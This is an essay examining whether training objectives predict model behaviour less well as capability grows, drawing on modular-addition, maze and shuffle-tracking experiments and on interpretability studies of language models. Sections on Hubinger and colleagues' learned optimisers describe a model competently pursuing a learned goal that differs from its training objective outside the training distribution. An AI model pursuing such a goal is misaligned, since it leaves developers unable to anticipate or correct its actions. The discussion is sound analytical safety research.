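Suppose developers score a maze network only on whether its path reaches the goal. A general solver still needs a rule for choosing the next square and a way to avoid repeating itself. The objective doesn't specify how to do either, so one solver might keep a record of every square it has visited, while another might follow the left-hand wall, which takes hardly any memory.

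In a model trained on text written by people, some of these parts may represent human aims. Hubinger and colleagues reason that people often act as optimisers, so a system that predicts them well will probably have some machinery for reasoning about optimisation. The system could then use the same machinery to do its own optimisation. They suggest that predicting a human judgement might even require a process similar to the judgement, including internal motives. This applies even when the task is not about people, provided that people produced the data.

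The paper by Hubinger and colleagues concentrates on reinforcement learning. A reader of the forum version suggested adding that a pure predictor, trained on sufficiently diverse data, could also become a learned optimiser. This is possible, but a predictor can represent a goal without having it. The imagined chess predictor would do better if it represented Carlsen's wish to win, but having that goal itself would not help. Its loss depends on matching the moves Carlsen actually played, so choosing a stronger move would increase the loss.

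A sceptic can accept all of this and find it harmless, since every useful program contains parts that its specification leaves out. The specification of a sorting program, for example, requires the items to come out in order but doesn't cover how to compare or swap them. Dozens of sorting algorithms meet that requirement, and a user can predict the output without knowing which one the program uses.

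A correct sorting program is predictable because its specification determines the right output for every possible list. Training checks a network only on a sample of inputs. In a maze where all the walls connect to the outer boundary, a solver that follows the left-hand wall always reaches the goal eventually, and so does one that keeps a record of visited squares. If all the training mazes are like this, the two solvers score equally well despite their different algorithms. Their results can differ in a maze with free-standing walls, which training never included, because the wall follower can circle forever without reaching a goal in the middle.

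This premise therefore establishes a description gap for any algorithm, whether or not it has a goal. The gap makes behaviour harder to predict only when training leaves several procedures possible.

### 4. Greater capacity brings more algorithms within reach

A small network cannot implement a long procedure, however much the procedure would lower its loss. Hubinger and colleagues use "model capacity" to mean the breadth of the set of algorithms that training can find. A broader set is more likely to include a learned optimiser, provided that training rewards one. For the same reason, they expect optimisers to be more likely in designs that can perform a wide range of computations, such as networks with memory.

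This is in tension with the earlier premise about limited capacity, because a larger network can learn more general procedures but loses one of the reasons to learn them. Training gets as much performance as it can from a network of a given size, which favours compressed procedures. If developers enlarge the network and keep the same data, that pressure eases. A network with 87,000 bits to spare can keep the table of sums.

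A defender of the argument can reply that developers usually give larger models more data and more varied tasks, which may use up the extra capacity. They can also reply that some pressures towards simplicity do not depend on limited capacity. Some of these come from penalising large weights or using the same weights in many places, and networks tend to fit simple functions even without any penalty. The adding network had enough capacity to memorise its training sums and still went on to learn the general method.

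A more serious difficulty is that a more capable model usually has a lower loss, which rules algorithms out. To put the two effects together, let k be capacity, A(k) the algorithms that training can reach at that capacity, and ℓ(k) the loss that such models achieve. The remaining candidates are

C(k) = { a in A(k) : L(a) ≤ ℓ(k) }

As k rises, the set of reachable algorithms A(k) grows, which adds candidates, and the loss ℓ(k) falls, which removes some. Suppose a small network can reach 1,000 algorithms and one in ten achieves the network's loss, leaving 100 candidates. A larger network can reach 100,000. If one in 10,000 achieves its lower loss, 10 candidates remain and underdetermination seems to have shrunk. If one in 100 does, 1,000 remain. These numbers are invented, and the general argument doesn't determine the real ones. Even a correct count wouldn't show how much the remaining candidates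 differ from one another.

A lower loss rules out algorithms that make errors on the training data, but not those that fail only on other inputs. Imagine training text that includes each of the million sums of two numbers from 0 to 999. A small model might store the 10,000 most common sums and guess at the rest. A larger model with nearly zero loss on these sums must either store them all or calculate them. But none of the sums contains a seven-digit number, so a model that can carry digits to any length has the same loss as one whose method fails after three digits. The loss won't distinguish the two methods until developers add longer sums to the data.

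Loss figures published in 2026 give some idea of how strong this constraint has been in practice. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI base models on a fixed set of the company's own code, which OpenAI had held out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, but since February 2026 it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. The test text is the same for every model, so its unpredictability, H, is also the same, provided the figures allow for changes in how models divide text into tokens. The whole fall then comes from the models' probabilities moving closer to the true ones. On text like this, the next-token objective is now eliminating candidates much faster.

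By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss had changed little in the almost three years before that, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but the held-out data set is small.

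A comparison in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) supports the same point. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and reinforcement learning accounted for much of the gain. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss would not reflect this gain because it measures how well the raw model compresses text and does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage.

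During those years, capability rose while the next-token constraint stayed roughly the same. Reinforcement learning also constrains the model, because it has to earn the reward, but a right-or-wrong check gives at most one bit of information about an entire answer, while next-token prediction scores every token. If capability comes from better pretraining, the case for growing underdetermination is weak, at least on text like the training text. The case is stronger if capability comes from rewards for final answers, because these leave the model much freer in how it reaches them.

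### 5. The objective becomes a poorer guide to new situations

Hubinger and colleagues point out that after training, a model's output depends on its weights and no longer directly on the objective. This makes little practical difference on familiar inputs, because training kept the weights that scored well on them, but training did not directly select the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

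The first four premises support a wide description gap and, under some conditions, a larger set of candidate algorithms. But algorithms can differ greatly inside and still give the same results, as sorting programs do. The premises do not establish that the candidates would behave differently in new situations and that these differences would grow with capability, which is required for behaviour to become harder to predict.

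The same premise about general procedures can also be used to argue for the opposite conclusion. A general procedure works on new cases. After the adding network switched to trigonometry, for example, it also gave the right sums for the held-back pairs. If growing capability means more changes of this kind, the objective should become a better guide to what a model does in new situations. Diverse training helps too, because it leaves fewer situations that are new.

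This argument is right about tasks where the standard of success carries over to new cases. A correct sum means the same thing for a held-back pair of numbers as for a training pair, so a competent model will get both right. In many new situations, the standard carries over less clearly. For example, there is no true next token to predict when a model is writing its own essay. Similarly, a reward for finishing a task may not determine what a model should do when two things that always occurred together in training no longer do. A more capable model will handle such a case more skilfully, but we can't tell from its skill which of the two it will pursue.

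Similarly, an observer may know roughly how capable the next model will be without knowing which specific things it will be able to do. Kaplan writes that the loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but Yudkowsky, in a remark that Mowshowitz quotes, observes that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

Language models also create situations that differ from their training. A LessWrong commenter, explaining an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, notes that a model learns to continue text written by people, but at run time has to continue its own. In a chess analysis, it may write that the queen was captured when it was not. Chess books don't contain this mistake, so the model is continuing an unfamiliar kind of text. It treats the error as true and makes further errors.

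Another commenter doubted that such errors must accumulate. Prompts are also unfamiliar text, and the model's own output is at least chosen to resemble its training data, so a reliable enough model might return to more familiar text as it writes. Later stages of training further weaken LeCun's argument. Reinforcement learning corrects the model based on answers it produced itself, so its own writing becomes part of the training distribution. Whether a situation is new to the model therefore depends on the whole sequence of objectives and data used in training.

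The argument does not require a learned optimiser. The wall follower has no goal beyond its next step, yet it behaves unexpectedly in a maze with free-standing walls. The premises about modelling the source of the data, hidden parts and capacity apply to any learned algorithm, as does the premise about general procedures once the toy model is set aside. An optimiser is necessary only for the version of the conclusion in which the model competently pursues the wrong thing. For example, an agent that had learned to seek red objects instead of doors would go straight to the wrong place, whereas the wall follower goes round in circles. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the difference between a learned goal and the objective could be arbitrarily large outside the training distribution.

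An optimiser would in one way be easier to predict than a collection of unrelated rules of thumb. Someone who knew its goal could predict that it would find a route to that goal even in a maze unlike any it had seen. But the learned goal cannot be inferred from the training objective alone.

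## Different algorithms that reach the same loss

If training leaves several algorithms possible, the effect on prediction depends on where they differ. Some give the same answer to every input, while others give different answers once inputs are longer than those in training. Addition on a clock with 53 hours is a harmless case, small enough to check by hand.

### Twenty-six ways to add

One way to add numbers modulo 53 is to treat each number as a rotation and do one rotation after the other. If the numbers 0 to 52 are spaced evenly around a dial, adding 30 and 40 means turning the pointer 30 places from 0 and then 40 more. Those 70 places make one full turn plus 17, so the pointer stops at 17, the right answer.

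The numbers can be placed on the dial in a different order. Suppose each number n sits at place 5n, counting around the dial as many times as needed. Then 30 sits at place 44, because 150 is two full turns plus 44, and 40 sits at place 41. Turning 44 + 41 = 85 places ends at place 32, and the number there is 17, since 5 × 17 is also 85. The multiplier, here 5, is the frequency k. Because 53 is prime, no two numbers land on the same place for any k from 1 to 52, so all of these frequencies work. Frequencies k and 53 − k give mirror images of the same dial, which leaves 26 different dials.

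The loss cannot tell these 26 apart. As in the network with 113 hours, each candidate answer c gets the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/53)

For 30 + 40, the right answer scores 1 at every frequency. The highest-scoring wrong answers, at 0.993, are 16 and 18 when k = 1, and 38 and 49 when k = 5. Changing the frequency only rearranges the same 53 scores among the candidates. If the network multiplies all the scores by 1,000, exponentiates them and divides by the total to get probabilities, the right answer has probability 0.998 and the loss is 0.0018 at all 26 frequencies.

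*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that when training starts from small random weights, the random starting angles determine which frequency comes to dominate each neuron.

Trained networks usually combine several frequencies because a single dial with k = 1 barely separates 17 from 18. If the network adds the scores from a second dial with k = 5, the right answer gets 2 and its closest rival gets 1.822, so the lead is about 25 times as large as with one dial. But this pair isn't special either, because frequencies 2 and 10 give exactly the same loss.

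All these networks return the right sum for all 2,809 pairs of numbers, so this is underdetermination with no prediction shortfall at all.

### Clocks, pizzas and the counting of algorithms

Networks that place numbers around a clock dial may also differ in how they add them. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported two methods in networks that added on a clock with 59 hours. The "clock" method adds the two numbers' angles, which requires multiplying internal quantities. The "pizza" method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and doubling that angle gives 4.

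The pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 have different sums, but both have their midpoint at the centre of the clock. Using several dials with different frequencies fixes most of these failures, because numbers that are opposite on one dial are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut a pizza network down to one dial, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three dials it was 91.4%. A clock network with three dials kept 100% accuracy. The method a network learned depended on its width and on its attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each position draws on the others. Small changes could switch a network sharply from one method to the other.

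This result became a standard example of networks learning different algorithms from the same data, but it is now disputed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues studied the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, treating all the neurons that shared a frequency as one group. In the first layer after attention, both kinds of network arranged the inputs in the same flat disc, the shape expected of the pizza method. The paper concludes that the clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds a common method at a more abstract level. Each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced candidate answers, and the answer is the candidate on which the groups agree. This resembles the Chinese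 Remainder Theorem, which implies, for example, that 8 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5.

The number of algorithms depends on how detailed the description is. Listing frequencies will yield a great many, though there may be only one if the description covers just how the groups of neurons combine. The count is a poor measure of underdetermination unless it comes with a reason why the differences matter.

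Two networks with the same algorithm and nearly the same answers can respond differently to further training on a new objective, and current models are trained on several objectives in turn. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add on a clock with 31 hours and changed only how the training signal reached the neurons. Under standard training, some neurons received much larger gradients than others, and the computation was concentrated in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. When every neuron received a gradient of the same size, the computation spread across about 254. Both versions used the same trigonometric method, with test accuracies of 99.8% and 97.6%. The spread-out networks coped better when the researchers deleted neurons at random, but the concentrated ones learned subtraction about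 twice as fast, largely by recruiting their idle neurons.

### What independent networks share

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) starts from the premise that training selects for behaviour but does not determine the internal wiring. The paper looks for what separately trained networks have in common rather than describing one network in detail. The method finds directions in a layer's activity that both vary a lot between inputs and strongly affect the output, and the few strongest form a "core". Ablation then tests whether the core is sufficient, meaning the network still performs well with only the core, and necessary, meaning performance collapses without it. Finally, the method fits a simple mathematical rule to how the core's state changes.

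His simplest task is a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the chances for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Three small transformers, each from a different random start, learned to predict a chain with four symbols. All three came close to the best possible accuracy, but their weights were almost unrelated. In each network, a core of three dimensions out of 64 was necessary and sufficient for the task. The cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, but after a change of coordinates they matched with a correlation of about 0.99. The rule fitted to each core also reproduced the numbers that govern how quickly the current symbol's influence fades in the chain.

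Much of this agreement follows from the task. Three dimensions are enough to keep four symbols apart, and any two such arrangements of four points match exactly after a suitable change of coordinates. The chain's rates would also appear in almost any core that distinguishes the symbols, because the data move from symbol to symbol at those rates whatever the network does. The ablations are more informative because they show the networks rely on these three dimensions.

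The addition networks had more possible solutions. Schiffman trained three transformers on the 53-hour clock, and all of them grokked, meaning they suddenly went from memorising answers to generalising, at around 800 passes through the data. At that point the fitted rules became rotations. Each network used different frequencies, and more of them than the one it needed.

He then continued training to 20,000 passes, and the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50. The networks were already getting the sums right. The pressure came from weight decay, the steady pull of all weights towards zero, which one might expect to produce a smaller core. The pull is stronger on large weights, however, because the penalty grows with the square of each weight. Suppose that the right answer needs a total lead of 1 and that all frequencies contribute equally:

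- One frequency at strength 1 costs 1² = 1.
- Two frequencies at strength 0.5 cost 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.
- All 26 frequencies at strength 1/26 cost 26 × (1/26)² ≈ 0.04.

Spreading the work across more frequencies minimizes the weight-decay penalty, and the networks did approach the maximum of 26. When Schiffman switched weight decay off after grokking, the cores stayed compact. Sager and colleagues found that weight decay left many neurons unused, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the other results, because they counted neurons instead of frequencies and used a different kind of network.

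This growth bears on the widening claim because longer training should make networks more alike, even as each becomes more redundant. Networks that use only a handful of the 26 frequencies can differ in which ones they use, but that difference disappears once they use them all. Schiffman also found that networks grok sooner on larger clocks, which offer more equivalent frequencies, and that networks trained on clocks with 11, 13 or 17 hours did not grok within 50,000 steps. Training may reach a solution more easily when there are many equivalent ones.

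Toy tasks could be misleading about language models, so Schiffman also examined six pretrained language models, from the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion. He looked at subject–verb agreement ("the key is" but "the keys are"). In every model, a single direction in a late layer carried most of the distinction between singular and plural, and flipping it reversed the choice of verb form. After "The key next to the cabinets", the flip in one case lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. When Schiffman applied the flip throughout a longer text, the models made agreement errors with other verbs too. A sentence's position along this direction correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 between GPT-2 models, and at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families.

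Every model of English has to track whether a subject is singular or plural, so it's not very surprising that they all have a variable for it. They could still differ in how they find the subject in a complicated sentence. A second task provides more direct evidence of a shared procedure. In "After Anna and Ben left the office, Ben handed the keys to", a model has to detect that Ben appears twice and answer with Anna. Schiffman found two cores for this, one at the repeated name and one at the end of the sentence. He fitted a linear map from the first core to the second, then changed the first and checked how well the map predicted the second's response. A model's own map accounted for 77% of the response on average, a map from another model for 60%, and a map with scrambled alignment for none. At least part of this step therefore works the same way across models. But each of these cores came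 from a question the researcher had chosen in advance, so they can't show what fraction of a model's computations have a counterpart in other models.

### Two ways to follow a shuffle

The most informative cases for prediction are those where different algorithms give different answers outside the training range. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found such a case using a task like the game with three cups and a hidden ball. They gave small language models sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and trained them to output the order of the objects after each rearrangement.

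The models combined neighbouring moves, whereas a person would probably follow the objects move by move. With eight moves, one layer merges them into four pairs, the next merges the pairs into two groups of four, and a third merges those into one overall rearrangement. A hundred moves need only seven rounds, because seven doublings reach 128. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm.

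Other models learned the parity-associative algorithm, which eliminates half of the possible answers before merging groups to work out the rest. Every rearrangement amounts to either an even or an odd number of swaps of two objects, and a model can find out which by counting the odd moves. For three objects, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB are even and the other three are odd, so this count leaves only three possible answers.

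The researchers told the two apart with probes and with activation patching, in which they replaced part of the network's activity with activity from a different input and checked whether the answer changed. The results fit the two descriptions but do not prove that the models follow them in every detail. Li and colleagues then varied the models' design, size, starting weights and data order.

| Model and earlier training | Algorithm it learned |
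|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained or not | About an even split |
| Pythia, pretrained on text | Mostly associative |
| Pythia, from random weights | Mostly parity-associative |
| Either, first trained to predict tokens in artificial "topic" documents | Associative |
| Either, from random weights, first trained to report only even or odd | Parity-associative |

Model size made little difference to which algorithm a model learned. In some cases, changing only the order of the training data switched a model from one algorithm to the other. An earlier objective could also change the algorithm. When a pretrained Pythia model was first trained on even and odd, it consistently switched to the shortcut, even though the final objective was the same.

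Both kinds of model were almost perfect on sequences up to about the length used in training, and the accuracy of both fell steeply beyond some greater length. The associative models generally stayed accurate for longer. The others still got even and odd right for a while after they began to get the order wrong, a pattern of mistakes that there was no reason to expect from the training objective. In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Belinda Li attributes the weaker performance to a rule of thumb that the models adopt early in training and then build into their mechanism.

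The associative models tended to learn faster and end with a slightly lower loss. An observer with precise loss figures might be able to tell the two algorithms apart in this task, but only if they already knew what the small difference meant. MIT suggests that much larger models would probably give similar results, because size had little effect, but this extrapolates a long way from small models and artificial data. The study does show that training runs with the same objective and examples can produce models that fail at different lengths.

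### Whether scale makes models more alike

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that larger models should become more alike because they can reach more algorithms, although the same premise also suggests that they should differ more. If one representation is best, large networks can all learn it, while a small network may be unable to and will learn an approximation instead. They add that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks should leave fewer candidates. They propose that capable models are converging on a shared statistical model of the world.

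They compare which inputs different models treat as similar. For each picture, they find its nearest neighbours in one model's internal space and in another's. If four out of ten neighbours are the same, the score for that picture is 0.4. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike by this measure. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models when the language models were given captions and the vision models were given the matching pictures.

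This was the best-known evidence for convergence until Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that several popular similarity scores rise with size even for unrelated networks. A wide network has more dimensions in which chance resemblances can occur. A deep one has more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items so that one model's picture of a cat may line up with the other's caption about a bridge, and recompute the score many times. They take a threshold τ near the top of these chance scores and rescale the original score s:

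calibrated score = (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2.

After this correction, the result depends on the measure. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of items. Its correlation with language-model ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and by this measure models no longer became steadily more alike with size. The correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that models converge on local neighbourhoods.

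In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. They added a global measure that ignores exact distances, which links all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length and counts how many links two models share. Agreement on this tree also grew with capability after calibration, but it weakened as they required the lengths of the links to match more closely. The better-supported claim is therefore that models converge on which things belong together, both nearby and across the whole collection. Gröger and colleagues tested older open language models that were far less capable than those of 2026, so the trend may not continue unchanged.

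Even a perfect similarity score would not show what the models represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes this as the disjunction problem: it is hard to tell whether an internal state stands for one thing or something that accompanies it. In the mazes where every door is red, a model that represents doors and a model that represents red things would arrange the scenes in much the same way, so a score computed on those scenes could not distinguish them.

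Similar representations can also lead to different reasoning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The study divided each model's layers at the first point where a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA score between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. These scores were not calibrated, and untrained networks scored 0.864 with one another, higher than the trained ones, so the 0.875 is weak evidence of a shared understanding. The drop is harder to dismiss, because a model's width is the same on both sides of the dividing point. It suggests that the models take in a problem in similar ways and diverge as they produce an answer.

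*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compares how two coding models represent 58 constructs in Python and 57 in Rust. One is a Qwen model and the other a DeepSeek model, each with about 7 billion parameters. Wilam looked for neurons that respond to a construct such as a loop wherever it occurs, but not to the same keyword in a comment. The models largely agreed on which constructs had the most of these neurons, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But in both languages, the neurons were most distinctive around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, and they built up differently across the layers. Two models are too few to show whether design, data or chance caused the difference.

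Different circuits can carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits, small sets of connections that can do a task by themselves, from Pythia models of five sizes. The task was to copy a token that had followed the same sequence earlier. Searches using common tokens found different circuits than searches using rare tokens, but circuits found with one kind of token also worked for the other. Even repeating the same search gave different circuits. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits had in common recovered at least 99% of the performance. The researchers also trained small networks on a task with two separate rules, and their tests found two mechanisms there, which showed that the tests could detect a real difference. Some reported differences between algorithms may therefore come from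 the search for circuits rather than from the model.

The comparison at the largest scale concerns single neurons. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons in separately trained models that were each other's closest match across millions of tokens. They call these Rosetta neurons, and studied them in language models of up to 30 billion parameters. Their number grew with the total number of neurons N roughly as

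number of Rosetta neurons ∝ N^α, with α between 0.5 and 0.7

If α is 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of the total falls to about a fifth of what it was. Each Rosetta neuron also came to respond more selectively to one kind of content, while the other neurons continued to respond to several kinds.

Larger models have more identifiable parts in common, but a growing majority of their neurons have no close counterpart in other models. Dravid and colleagues attribute this to competition for space, in which the most useful features get their own neurons and the others share neurons in combinations that vary from model to model. The unmatched neurons may therefore carry the same information in a different arrangement. A falling share of matching neurons shows a wider gap only for someone who wants to interpret a new model neuron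 by neuron.

### Which kinds of sameness would help prediction

Convergence would let an observer apply knowledge of one model to the next, but it would not make the objective more informative. If every network trained on shuffles had learned the parity shortcut, someone who had tested one network could have predicted the pattern of errors on long sequences for all the others, but someone who knew only the objective still would not have foreseen it.

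Knowing that two models group inputs in the same way helps only a little in predicting what they will do on new ones. It shows which distinctions the models can draw, and so perhaps which new cases they will treat alike, but two models that represent a maze in the same way may still head for different targets in it. A shared variable confirmed by ablation is more useful. If a sentence leads a model to set the singular–plural axis wrongly, an observer can expect the wrong verb from that model and from others that use the same axis. The observer still needs to know which sentences mislead the model.

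To predict behaviour in new situations, an observer needs models to share the rule that links inputs to answers and the limits beyond which that rule fails. The models do not need similar weights or layouts. The 26 dials differ internally but agree on every sum, while the two shuffle algorithms both merge moves in groups but fail at different lengths. Most measures of convergence with scale compare representations on ordinary inputs, so they do not test whether models share the same rule and limits.

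Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, count representations that recur across models among the signs that such a theory is emerging. They expect it to predict mainly averages and other coarse statistics. It could therefore help a great deal in predicting how fast the loss will fall, but less in predicting what one particular model will do. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two shuffle algorithms, so the best forecast from the objective and the design gives each algorithm a probability of 0.5. The forecast for a Pythia model can be much more definite if the observer knows whether the model was pretrained on text, but the shuffle task's objective does not include that information.

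## What models trained to predict the next word compute

Li and colleagues designed the shuffle task, so they had a good idea of which procedures to look for. Researchers don't have that knowledge when they study a language model trained on ordinary text, but they have worked out parts of a few computations in considerable detail. In two cases, they confirmed their account by changing the model's internal activity and watching the output change.

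### Planning a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, wrote a rhyming couplet, it often had candidates for a line's last word before it began the line. They had expected it to improvise up to the last word and only then look for one that rhymed and made sense. By that point there may be no such word.

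Their method builds a more readable copy of part of the model, made up of 30 million features. Each feature is active on only a few inputs and often matches a recognisable concept, such as a word or a sound. They trace which features strengthen which others and draw a graph of the steps that led to an output. Because the copy is imperfect, the graph is only a hypothesis, which they test by changing the same features in the original model.

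Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". An important step in the graph occurred at the newline between the two lines, where features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that led to "habit", as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". Adding a feature for "green" also made that word a likely ending, but only when the researchers added it at the newline. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, Claude ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time.

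The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which led to the word "like". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed this part of the line as well as the rhyme. This suggests that the model was using the planned word to write the line, not only predicting a likely rhyme early.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiment shows that a model trained to predict tokens can plan a line, but not that it usually does.

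### Counting characters to the end of a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the break, a model has to work out whether the next word will fit. If the width is 40 characters, "Four score and seven years ago our" takes up 34, and adding a space and "fathers" would make 42, so the line has to end. But the text doesn't state the width, and tokens don't come with character counts.

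Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku makes this prediction:

1. Several attention heads, the units that bring in information from earlier tokens, estimate the characters since the last line break. They allow about four characters per token and correct for long or short tokens.
2. A partly different set of heads estimates the line width from earlier lines.
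3. "Boundary heads" compare the two estimates to find how many characters remain.
4. Later layers compare this remainder with the length of the likely next word, and raise the probability of a line break if the word is too long.

The model represents the count as a position along a curve. Its average internal activity for each count from 1 to 150 gives 150 points, which form a twisting curve that almost fits in six dimensions. A straight line would need a very large range of values to keep 150 positions far enough apart, and giving each count its own dimension would use more dimensions than necessary.

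The curve also makes it simple to compare the current count with the line width. A boundary head rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The match is then strongest just before the line is full, whatever its width. One of these heads gives similar outputs when 5 or 17 characters remain, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

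Ablation confirmed that the model uses the curve. Removing the curve's six dimensions hurt predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. In another test, the researchers replaced the activity for a count of 42 with the average activity for other counts, which changed whether Claude broke the line. A simple probe would have been misleading, because it could read off the count almost perfectly by fitting the numbers to a straight line, although they lie on a curve.

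Understanding the mechanism also led the researchers to a small error that they had no reason to expect from the training objective alone. Some of the counting heads respond to "@@", which marks positions in listings of changes to code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction of the next one. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested had a modest effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols.

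### Tracking the hidden state of the source

Text comes from a source whose state the reader cannot observe directly, and good prediction depends on estimating that state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studies sources simple enough to calculate the ideal estimate exactly. One of these sources repeats three steps, outputting 0, then 1, then either 0 or 1 at random. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point has to infer which step comes next.

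The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far. It changes with each token x according to

new belief = (old belief × T(x)) / total

T(x) is a table that gives, for each pair of hidden states, the probability that the source outputs x and moves from the first state to the second. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the observer begins with a probability of 1/3 for each step and reads a 1. The "1" step always produces this digit, so it contributes 1/3. The random step produces it half the time and contributes 1/6. After division by the total of 1/2, there is a 2/3 chance that the random step comes next and a 1/3 chance that the "0" step does. Further updates give these results:

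| Digits so far | Belief about the next step | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the digit after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Each step 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | Certainly random | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | "0" step 1/2, "1" step 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

All three rows give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the digit after it. If a network is scored only on the next digit, distinguishing the rows would not seem to improve its score.

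Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on tokens from such sources and looked for the belief states inside. For a source with three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the theory predicts that the possible beliefs form a fractal. When they fitted a linear map from the network's 64 internal numbers to the beliefs, the fractal appeared. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, but it did not appear when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

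Another source outputs two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's internal states closely followed distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95), but not differences between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore preserved distinctions that were not needed to predict the next token. But the fitted map is a kind of probe, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence about rhymes and line breaks.

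The most important point for the widening claim is that the researchers derived the fractal from the source of the data before they looked inside the network. The description gap is much smaller for someone who knows the source that well, but nobody knows the hidden states behind internet text.

Even when the process that generates the training data is known, it doesn't completely determine how a network represents it. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five hidden processes into one stream of tokens. Tracking every combination of their states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. The networks used about 10, and larger networks with room for all 242 gave similar results. The networks have an inductive bias toward tracking the processes separately. When the researchers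 made the processes depend on each other, separate tracking lost information and made predictions worse, but the networks still began with it and added dimensions only later in training.

### Why training builds features the next token does not need

The three routes that Rofin and colleagues identified explain such features, and each corresponds to one part of the gradient for a feature at a given position:

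total gradient = direct + pre-cached + shared

The direct part comes from the next prediction, the pre-cached part from later predictions, and the shared part from using the same weights elsewhere. In the digit example, a network could learn to distinguish "0, 1" from "1, 0" through the pre-cached part, because the distinction helps it predict the digit after next.

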